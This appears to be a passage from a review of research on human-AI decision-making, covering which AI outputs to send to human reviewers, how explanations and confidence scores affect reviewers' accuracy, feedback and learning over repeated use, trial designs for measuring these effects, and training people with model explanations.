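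Suppose that the designer of this system tests the explanation on 200 outputs drawn at random, of which 20 are wrong. If reviewers fix and spoil answers at the same rates as before, the results are:

| Outputs in the test | Errors | Net gain without explanation | Net gain with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 least confident | 60 | 42 − 14 = 28 | 30 − 7 = 23 |
| 200 at random | 20 | 14 − 18 = −4 | 10 − 9 = 1 |

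The explanation raises accuracy in the random test but lowers it on the uncertain outputs that reviewers will get. At these rates, the explanation helps only if fewer than 20% of the reviewed outputs are wrong. Without an explanation, reviewers introduce more errors than they correct in the random test, but they correct a net 28 answers on the uncertain outputs.

In practice, the rates will probably change too, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people. In Bondi and colleagues' data, individual volunteers were right on about 96% of photographs. When 198 online participants labelled 80 of the photographs that the model had sent for review, they were right on only 58.4% of those shown without any information from the model. This comparison exaggerates the drop somewhat, because the participants were different people and the researchers chose the 80 photographs so that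 the model was right on exactly half. Still, on the photographs that the model got wrong, participants did no better than chance without its predictions.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found a similar overlap when 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, on cases chosen to cover all levels of the AI's confidence equally. The gap was smaller where the AI was unsure, but people were less accurate than the AI at every level. Replacing the AI's uncertain answers with theirs would therefore have lowered accuracy.

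A model can also be much less accurate on the cases sent to people than it is overall. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that routes labelling work for online shopping and assigned 21.7% of cases to people. The main model was right on only 39.7% of those cases, compared with 68.0% of all cases. A reviewer who learned to trust the model on typical cases would be badly prepared for the ones they were assigned.

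### Checking facts with an AI's evidence or its verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both which outputs to send to reviewers and what information to show them. The aim was amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024 were accurate. Trained raters supplied the correct answers.

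The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence, which was fairly well calibrated.

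The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 online participants were individually right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among those who rated each sentence was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). Replacing the AI's answer with the majority vote wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%, significantly above the AI alone (p = .012).

The gain came from 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Routing achieved synergy because people, though worse than the AI overall, were better on the sentences that were hardest for it.

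The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so 89.3% is probably a little too high, but a range of thresholds below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone. The published figures imply that the 280 sentences contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors. No person checked the other 125, so even perfect reviewers would have reached only about 93.5%.

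Jain and colleagues then compared ten ways of presenting these hard sentences, with about 72 people in each group. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. These three groups show the main pattern:

| Shown to people | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
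| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the other two in its row.) People who saw the full output were the most accurate when the AI was right, but they were much less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing people only quotations and search results improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall (p = .023).

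The AI's searches were useful even on sentences where its verdicts were unreliable. This fits the view that people benefit most from explanations they can check. In practice, a system can show people what it found without showing its verdict. Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference, so the AI's choice of passages seems to have mattered.

Showing one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" did not help either. People who saw this debate followed fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw the full output, but scored only 64.9%. They had twice as much to read as any other group, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it.

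To test the whole process, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and combined their majority vote with the AI's confident answers. Accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the earlier combination with unaided people (p = .001). Some of the gain may come from practice, because people who had already taken part could also give the later ratings.

A third round compared equally practised groups. The combination was about as accurate with unaided people (90.3%) as with people who saw quotations (90.5%). By this round, showing individuals the AI's full output with its confidence score made them significantly less accurate on the 280 sentences (70.0% against 74.1%). The evidence for hiding the AI's verdict on uncertain outputs is therefore stronger than the evidence that quotations will keep raising accuracy.

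### Telling people that the model is unsure

A reviewer may also see the confidence score, or just a message that the model has deferred. Bondi and colleagues varied whether people saw this message and whether they saw the model's prediction. People were right on 61.9% of the photographs when they saw only the message, compared with 58.4% when they saw neither. The researchers suggest that the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, and people who saw it without the message were right on only 41.9% of the photographs the model got wrong.

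A similar message had a different effect on clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For one group of clinicians, the system hid the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you".

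| On conditions the AI got wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed they understood that it wasn't one. They may also have focused on the diagnoses that the AI still showed for the same patient. That could not have happened in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, because each photograph had only one question.

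In many evaluations of selective prediction, researchers fill in the cases where the model would have deferred with answers that people gave without AI, rather than observing people using the system. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that this can understate the number of missed treatments, because people who know that an AI has declined to answer may decide differently from people who have no AI.

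Confidence scores affect when people follow AI advice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the scores followed the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them followed it about equally often at every confidence level. The same was true when participants had to hand over a decision without seeing the AI's answer. Yet the scores did not make final decisions significantly more accurate. People already agreed with most of the confident predictions, and on the uncertain ones their own answers were no better than the AI's.

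Zhang and colleagues also tried bar charts of SHAP scores, because the chart for an uncertain prediction should show features pushing it in both directions. People who saw the charts followed uncertain and confident predictions about equally often, and their accuracy didn't improve. But only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It supports showing confidence scores more strongly than it counts against showing explanations.

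Confidence scores can mislead people if they are badly calibrated. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people identified objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three classifiers. Showing the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, which may explain the harm, but the experiment could not separate the effects of poor calibration and poor accuracy.

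### Uncertainty about parts of an answer

A single score doesn't tell the reviewer which part of a long answer to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared more detailed displays. Their 192 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web. There were 48 people in each of four groups:

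- no uncertainty information;
- one score for the whole output;
- scores for the main claim and for each argument for or against it, laid out as a diagram (relation-level uncertainty);
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability (token-level uncertainty).

| | None | Whole output | Relation | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
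| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

(An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without uncertainty information.)

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, although it was meant to show them where to be careful. Agreement rose by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the extra agreement could not improve accuracy.

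People who saw the diagram checked less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. One participant skipped outside sources because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". The whole-output score lowered people's confidence without clearly changing how often they agreed or checked.

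The experiment can't show that level of detail alone caused the differences, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word scores came from the model's probabilities, while the model generated the other scores as text, and only the diagram set out arguments for and against the answer. The researchers also didn't adjust the models' scores, which were often overconfident, so better scores might help more. Even so, a designer who adds such a display to a review system should record whether people still open the sources.

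### When people choose what to delegate

The systems above use a threshold to select which cases a person sees. People can also decide when to let an AI act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 24 quiz matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one part of each match, an AI teammate could answer without anyone seeing its answer first, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Players could mute the AI for the rest of the game. One team muted an AI after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question about Christ.

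Across 387 such decisions, the AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on. The teams achieved 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew all the answers in advance. They muted at the best moment only 9% of the time and too late 73% of the time, but this standard is harsh because nobody could have foreseen each AI's next mistake.

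In the other part of the match, teams gave an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided together on a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AIs' answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

When people and the AI agents disagreed, choosing the more confident answer was hardly better than chance. The agents used different models and methods, so a confidence score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. A system that applies one confidence threshold to several models would have the same problem unless its designers first put the scores on a common scale.

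Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the researchers did not vary the explanations at random, and the AIs may have cited clues more often on questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Teams also trusted explanations that contained quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

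### Errors the model is sure about

A review system that sends only uncertain outputs to people will miss confident errors, which can be common. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small open models on questions about company accounts and compared each answer with eight repeated attempts. When all eight agreed with the answer, it was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B got about 30 of every 100 answers wrong, and for 19 of those 30, all eight attempts agreed with the wrong answer.

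Wang also calculated how many of Qwen3-8B's errors reviewers would see if they could check 20% of its answers:

| How the system chooses answers to review | Share of errors sent to reviewers |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 37% |
| A probe of the model's internal activity | 45% |

The probe is a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activations as it generates text. There were so many wrong answers that even a perfect ranking could have sent only about two-thirds of them to reviewers. Still, the results suggest that the 60% in the worked example is optimistic for some tasks. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, and this one became less accurate when Wang applied it to a different set of financial questions.

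Reviewing more outputs catches more errors but still leaves some. In a financial example in *Pinocchio* (2026), reviewing the half of the outputs with the lowest confidence would cover 83% of the errors. Of the 571 outputs that the system labelled reliable, 27 (4.7%) were wrong.

Reviewers see only the uncertain outputs, so their corrections can't be used to estimate how many errors remain among the outputs the system accepted. To estimate that number, an organisation can audit a random sample of the accepted outputs. In the worked example, 5% of the 800 accepted outputs are wrong, so an audit of 100 would find about 5 errors. If it found 5, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 2% to 11%, or 13 to 90 errors among the 800. An audit of that size would detect a serious problem but not a slight improvement in the system.

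Auditors have to be more accurate than ordinary reviewers. The reviewers in the example recognise 70% of errors but change 10% of right answers. If they audited 100 accepted outputs of which 5 were wrong, they would report about 13 errors, 9 or 10 of them false alarms. A better audit would have several experts answer each question before seeing the model's answer, and investigate any disagreement.

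Audits have to get larger as models improve. If an audit of 100 outputs finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with the same certainty that the rate is below 0.1%, an audit would have to find no errors in about 3,000 outputs.

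## How results change with feedback and repeated use

Most experiments consist of a single session, as *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out, but a reviewer may check the same model's outputs every working day for a year. Over time, people may learn where the AI makes mistakes. They may also grow complacent and stop checking it, or start to ignore it after too many false alarms.

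An average over a short session can't show which of these is happening. Suppose one team's accuracy rises steadily from 70% to 80% over 30 cases, while another's falls steadily from 80% to 70%. Both teams average 75%, but we would expect the first to do better on the next 30 cases.

### Studies with and without feedback

People can learn when to rely on an AI only if they find out when it was wrong. The simplest method is outcome feedback, where people see the correct answer after each case.

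In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, which had found negative synergy on average. The typical study had one session with no practice or outcome feedback, and the median number of cases was 30. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback, and only 3 of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

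The re-analysis gave these estimates of average synergy (Hedges' g, with 95% intervals):

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Conditions with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback made no clear difference for people who had no explanations. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

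This is a comparison between studies, and none of the 74 randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from conditions with explanations alone, and the interval for the 24 includes zero. The result kept the same direction when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, but studies can differ in many ways at once.

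The 24 effect sizes also came from only four papers. One of them reports Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which helps make combining explanations with feedback look successful, although its teams did just as well without explanations.

### Experiments that randomise feedback

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that tested explanations and outcome feedback together. The 1,511 online participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimates for the same couples and could revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned which explanation participants saw (none, a chart of what influenced the model's estimates overall, or a chart of what influenced its estimate for the particular couple) and whether they learned the outcome after each couple.

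Feedback increased the weight that people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It clearly improved accuracy in only one of them, by about half as much. Explanations had no reliable effect on accuracy or on the weight people gave to the advice. There was also no sign that explanations worked better with feedback than without it, which is evidence against the pattern in the meta-analysis. However, the results were based on only ten couples, so people had little time to learn.

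Greater reliance improved accuracy so little partly because feedback made people's revisions more extreme. Suppose someone first says 50% and the AI says 70%. With feedback, people more often went past the AI's figure, for instance to 85% (21% of revisions, compared with 8% without feedback). They also more often moved away from it, for instance to 40% (7% compared with 3%). After following the AI to a worse answer than their own, people gave its advice less weight on the next couple of cases, and their errors grew. One bad outcome is weak evidence about a model that is right 79% of the time, so these participants were partly reacting to chance.

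Feedback had a stronger effect in experiments with a language model as the adviser. In one of four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for the right answer to each of the first four questions, or for the wrong answer to all four. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers chose a question that the student had already answered correctly and confidently. This table shows how many students gave up their right answer:

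| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not detectably distinguish between the two assistants. With feedback, they became much more wary of the bad one. But students who had learned that their assistant had been right every time were also more likely to go along with its first mistake. Feedback taught them how far to trust the assistant in general, which is not the same as spotting an error. The top row is more relevant for a system that is usually right.

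In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received feedback changed how much they relied on an assistant within four questions. When they disagreed with the accurate assistant, they came to agree with it 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth. For the inaccurate assistant, the figure fell from 56% to 35%. Without feedback, reliance did not change systematically. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also gave participants no feedback and found no learning overall.

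People who get little feedback often judge an AI by how much it agrees with them, according to earlier work that Ahn and colleagues summarise. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that such rules of thumb can lead to both overreliance and underreliance. Someone who judges by agreement will find an AI reliable when it shares their mistakes and unreliable when it corrects them.

### When feedback teaches and when it fails

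Berger and colleagues expect people to learn well when feedback is accurate and prompt, and when cases have visible features that help to predict the right answer. They expect noise, delay or missing features to hinder learning. In three experiments for which they had results for every case, people learned over time to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

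People also need enough examples to learn from. Suppose an AI is usually reliable but gets 60% of one unusual kind of case wrong, and this kind makes up 5% of all cases. In a study with 30 cases, a participant will see one or two of this kind and perhaps one error. Even with perfect feedback, a participant would need about 200 cases to see ten of this kind. A short study can show whether people learn how reliable an AI is overall, but it has little chance of showing whether they learn which unusual cases it tends to get wrong.

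Prompt and accurate feedback is less common outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may take a long time to appear, that a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, and that some questions never get a definite answer. Feedback can also be one-sided. A doctor who orders a biopsy on an AI's advice soon finds out if it was unnecessary. If the AI advises against a biopsy and the patient is ill, the doctor may not find out for months, if ever. Doctors who learn about the AI's false alarms but not its misses might start to ignore the alarms.

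When an outcome depends on a series of decisions, people may learn the wrong lesson from it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game. Each minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI advised on attack and another on defence. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one. But they often didn't identify the decisions that had caused the failure, or blamed the wrong adviser, so many of the changes had little to do with the real problem. Every game had delayed outcomes, so the study can't show how much better people would have done with immediate ones.

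### Learning the task itself

People can also get better at catching an AI's errors by learning more about the task. Someone who learns to tell a crow from a grackle can notice when the AI mislabels one, even without knowing which birds it tends to confuse.

In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) asked 100 online participants to identify four species of black bird. Participants took a test of eight photographs, worked through 16 more with an AI, and then took another test of eight. The AI-assisted part used a sequential design, and half of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants received no feedback at any stage.

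One group saw only the AI's answer, while the other also saw photographs of the species the AI had named and of a similar one. The photographs had correct labels, so people could learn from them even when the AI's answer was wrong.

| | AI's answer only | Answer and example photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in test score (out of 8) | −0.19 | +0.63 |
| RAIR (wrong answers changed to the AI's right one) | 57.8% | 66.0% |
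| RSR (right answers kept against wrong advice) | 64.9% | 74.6% |

The difference in learning was significant (p = .04), but the differences in RAIR and RSR were not. If those two differences are real, they are large, because together they raise discrimination (RAIR + RSR − 1) from 23 to 41 points.

Schemmer and colleagues then tested whether learning accounted for better reliance. In their statistical model, people who learned more also had higher RSR. Learning was not related to RAIR overall, but the two had a weak positive relationship among people who saw the photographs. The researchers conclude that learning is one way to achieve appropriate reliance.

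The evidence for that last step is weak. The experiment randomized who saw the photographs but not how much they learned, so people who learned more may also have been more attentive or motivated. The simple correlation between learning and RSR was 0.18, so learning accounts for about 3% of the variation in RSR. People who saw the photographs also spent 12.6 minutes on the study, compared with 9 minutes for the others, and may have learned more just by looking at birds for longer.

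### Four effects of repeated use

All these kinds of learning and adaptation mean that the effect of an AI depends on how much people have already used it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define four effects that separate the possibilities. Let Yₜ be the average result on case t, such as accuracy, for people with a given history:

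global effect = Yₜ(always assisted) − Yₜ(never assisted)

immediate effect = Yₜ(assisted for the first time on case t) − Yₜ(never assisted)

habituation effect = Yₜ(always assisted) − Yₜ(assisted for the first time on case t)

skilling effect = Yₜ(assisted until case t, but not on it) − Yₜ(never assisted)

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. Suppose that accuracy on the hundredth case is as follows:

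| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never assisted | 66% |
| Assisted for the first time on this case | 74% |
| Assisted on every case, including this one | 80% |
| Assisted on every earlier case but not this one | 62% |

The global effect is 80 − 66 = 14 points. The immediate effect is 74 − 66 = 8, and the habituation effect is 80 − 74 = 6. The skilling effect is 62 − 66 = −4.

A study that gave people the AI only briefly would find a benefit of about 8 points and miss the other 6, which come from getting used to it. It would also miss that people who lose the AI after 99 cases do worse than people who never had it, which is the kind of loss that experiments on training and skill try to detect. When the system fails, their accuracy drops from 80% to 62%.

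A negative immediate effect with a positive habituation effect suggests that the AI is hard to use at first, and that people should practise before using it on real cases. The opposite signs suggest that an early benefit is wearing off. In the example, this would happen if people who always had the AI scored 70% instead of 80%, which would make the habituation effect −4.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people to find out why a benefit is wearing off, since the four effects don't show the reason. Measuring overreliance and underreliance would also help, because complacency increases overreliance and ignoring the AI increases underreliance.

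The immediate effect can itself change during a study, for reasons that have nothing to do with getting used to the AI:

change in global effect since case 1 = change in immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose the AI adds 10 points on the first case, and the global effect grows to 14 points by the hundredth. This 4-point increase combines a 6-point gain from habituation with a 2-point fall in the immediate effect, from 10 to 8. The fall might mean that unassisted people improved with practice, leaving the AI less to add.

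A researcher can study explanations in particular by giving everyone the AI's prediction and treating the explanation as the assistance. The skilling effect then measures how well people use predictions alone after they stop receiving explanations.

### Staggering when people gain and lose the AI

Measuring all four effects requires people with different histories. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns people to always have the AI, never have it, gain it at a certain point, or lose it at a certain point. With four cases per person, there are eight groups:

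| Group | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Loses it at case 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Loses it at case 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Loses it at case 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Gains it at case 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Gains it at case 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Gains it at case 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |

On case 3, the "always" group and the group that will lose the AI at case 4 have had it throughout, while the "never" group and the group that will gain it at case 4 have not had it at all. Comparing these assisted groups with these unassisted groups gives the global effect. Comparing the group that gains the AI at case 3 with the unassisted groups gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with the assisted groups gives the habituation effect. Comparing the group that loses the AI at case 3 with the unassisted groups gives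 the skilling effect.

The design assumes that the AI doesn't change and that participants don't influence each other. Doctors who work together may talk about the system, so the trial may have to randomise whole hospitals.

Few researchers look for any of these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some people used the AI more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access to it. An AI tool found the papers and extracted the data, and one of the researchers checked and corrected its work.

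### The trouble with randomising case by case

In 52 of those trials, the researchers randomised individual decisions, so the same person had the AI for some cases and not for others. This seems efficient, because each person serves as their own comparison, but nobody in such a trial experiences always having the AI or never having it.

Suppose that having the AI on half of all cases changes people half as much as having it on every case. In the earlier example, accuracy would then be 77% on assisted cases, halfway between 74% and 80%, and 64% on unassisted cases, halfway between 66% and 62%. The measured benefit would be 13 points, close to the true 14, but only because two errors nearly cancel. People have had less chance to get used to the AI, which lowers the estimate by 3 points, and their unassisted work has gotten worse, which raises it by 2.

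The errors won't always cancel. Wang and Baiocchi work out the bias for people who become more inclined to agree with the AI the more they use it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial with yes-or-no decisions,

bias = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of cases with assistance, a is the AI's accuracy, and b is how much constant use raises the chance of agreeing with it, beyond the immediate effect. If p is 0.5, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the trial underestimates the global effect by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 points. If people instead lose patience as they see the AI make mistakes, the trial overestimates the benefit, because they see only half the mistakes that they would see in daily use.

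A trial can even miss an effect entirely if too few cases include a prediction. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computed risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. In one of the paper's hypothetical models, a judge who wants to be consistent ignores the score unless it appears on more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score on half the cases will find no effect, even if the judge would follow the score once every case had one. The researchers who ran the Wisconsin trial found no sign that one case affected another, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak.

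Staggering avoids the bias but gives noisier estimates, because it compares different people and uses only some of them for each effect. Wang and Baiocchi simulated trials in which people grew more inclined to agree with the AI. To estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomising, the staggered design needed about 175 people when repeated use changed behaviour strongly and about 3,700 when it changed behaviour weakly. The median trial in their review had 89 people.

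A researcher with 89 people who wants only the global effect should give each person the AI either throughout the study or not at all, which avoids the bias and uses everyone in a single comparison. Four groups are enough to estimate all four effects at one point in time: people who always have the AI, people who never have it, people who gain it at that point and people who lose it then.

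## Training people on hard tasks with model explanations

To show that a model's explanations have taught people to do a task better on their own, an experiment needs:

- a test without AI before practice;
- practice on past cases with explanations;
- a control group that practises on the same cases for the same time but sees only the correct answers;
- a test without AI on new cases;
- another such test days or weeks later.

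Suppose an experiment of this kind gives these scores, with the first group seeing explanations as they decide:

| Group | Before | During practice | Right after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and explanations | 55% | 85% | 70% | 66% |
| Answers only | 55% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| No practice | 55% | – | 57% | 57% |

The effect of the explanations is the difference in improvement between the two groups that practised:

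(70 − 55) − (66 − 55) = 4 points

A month later, the gap has shrunk to 1 point. If the only control group had been the one without practice, the explanations would seem to have raised scores by 13 points, but most of that gain came from practising with the answers. Anyone who looked only at scores during practice would think that people had improved by 30 points.

Some experiments leave out the first test and rely on random assignment to make the groups equally good at the start. The test is still useful, because it shows whether people got worse and makes small effects easier to detect.

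### Better decisions without learning

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed that people's scores during assistance are a poor measure of how much they learn. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a given nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three different questions, one before practice, one during practice and one afterwards.

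For some facts, people learned only whether their practice answer was right. For others, they also got a one-sentence explanation after answering. For the rest, a simulated AI gave them advice that was always correct, and they did not find out whether their answer was right. The explanations were the same with and without the AI.

The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

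gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Going from 50% to 75%, for example, is a gain of 0.5. (If the score falls, they divide by the first score instead.) Each row below is a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people:

| Help from the AI | Gain during practice | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards with right/wrong only | Gain afterwards with right/wrong and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
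| Recommendation and explanation from the start | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation after a first answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions during practice. But when the AI recommended an answer, people learned no more than they did from being told "correct" or "not quite". They learned more only when they had to work out for themselves which meal the explanation supported. A replication of the third experiment gave the same result.

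The gains with right/wrong feedback alone may not reflect learning, because this measure can be positive by chance when each condition has only two or three questions. Someone who always has a 70% chance of being right would average a gain of about 0.08 on two-question tests. Comparing conditions is therefore more informative than looking at any single gain.

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people process an explanation more deeply when they need it to reach an answer. That fits the results, although no single experiment compared explanations with and without a recommendation. Leaving out the recommendation also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped the rest, with average gains of 0.39 and 0.26. Because the AI made no mistakes, the experiments can't show what people would learn from a wrong explanation.

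### Choosing examples and highlighting what matters

Machine teaching uses an algorithm to decide what a learner should see. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, used it to choose images for people learning to recognise butterflies, eye diseases and Chinese characters. Their program imagines a learner who holds one of many possible rules h and may switch to another when an image contradicts it. After the images T, the chance of holding each rule is

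P(h | T) ∝ P(h) × the product of P(correct label | h, image) over the images that h gets wrong

The program picks the image that most reduces the learner's expected error. Suppose a learner is equally likely to hold a perfect rule, a rule that mislabels 30% of all images, or a rule that mislabels 50%, so their expected error is 27%. If seeing a rule fail makes the learner a fifth as likely to hold it, relative to the other rules, an image that contradicts the 30% rule would lower the expected error to 25%. An image that contradicts the 50% rule would lower it to 18%, so the program shows that one.

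Mac Aodha and colleagues added a preference for typical images and for images whose explanations are easy to read. A neural network produced the explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image that indicate the correct label, such as the white spots on a queen butterfly's wings.

Online workers guessed the category of 20 images, getting feedback after each one, and then took a test of 20 new images without feedback. About 40 people took part in each combination of task and teaching method. Their average test scores were:

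| | Random images, labels only | Random images, labels and highlights | Chosen images, labels only | Chosen images, labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies (5 species) | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans (3 diagnoses) | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters (3) | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

The first two columns show the effect of highlights alone, because both groups saw randomly chosen images with the correct labels. Highlights added about 12 points each for retinal scans and characters. The 2-point difference for butterflies could easily be chance. The last two columns differ in the images as well as the highlights, because an older method without the added preferences chose the images for the labels-only group.

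Choosing examples helped a great deal with retinal scans but backfired with characters. The fourth image the program showed was an unusually written character, straight after a very different-looking example of the same character, and most learners got it wrong. The program had judged similarity by the neural network's features. When the researchers used people's judgements of similarity instead, and rated by hand how easy the explanations were to read, the score rose from 46.4% to 65.4%. A model of the learner can therefore make the teaching worse if it is wrong about what people find similar.

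Lai and colleagues taught people to spot fake hotel reviews and found no significant benefit from selecting the example reviews deliberately instead of at random. They tested two selection methods, one meant to cover as many of the model's important words as possible and one meant to repeat those words at intervals. They also tested a list of rules, and rules combined with examples. Each tutorial had 80 participants, and none was significantly better than another. Only the rules alone and the random examples were significantly better than no training.

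The group without training saw no practice reviews. People in the example tutorials guessed each label and then saw the right answer and the highlights, so their improvement may have come from practising with answers. The experiment shows that people learned from the tutorials, but it doesn't show whether the explanations helped them learn.

People's opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to their accuracy. About 90% of those who got both rules and examples found the tutorial useful, the highest share of any group, but they were no more accurate than people in the other groups.

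Interviews suggest why the gains were small. Of 12 people who studied highlighted examples while thinking aloud, 7 simply memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the words were highlighted. Lai and colleagues conclude that tutorials should also explain why a feature matters.

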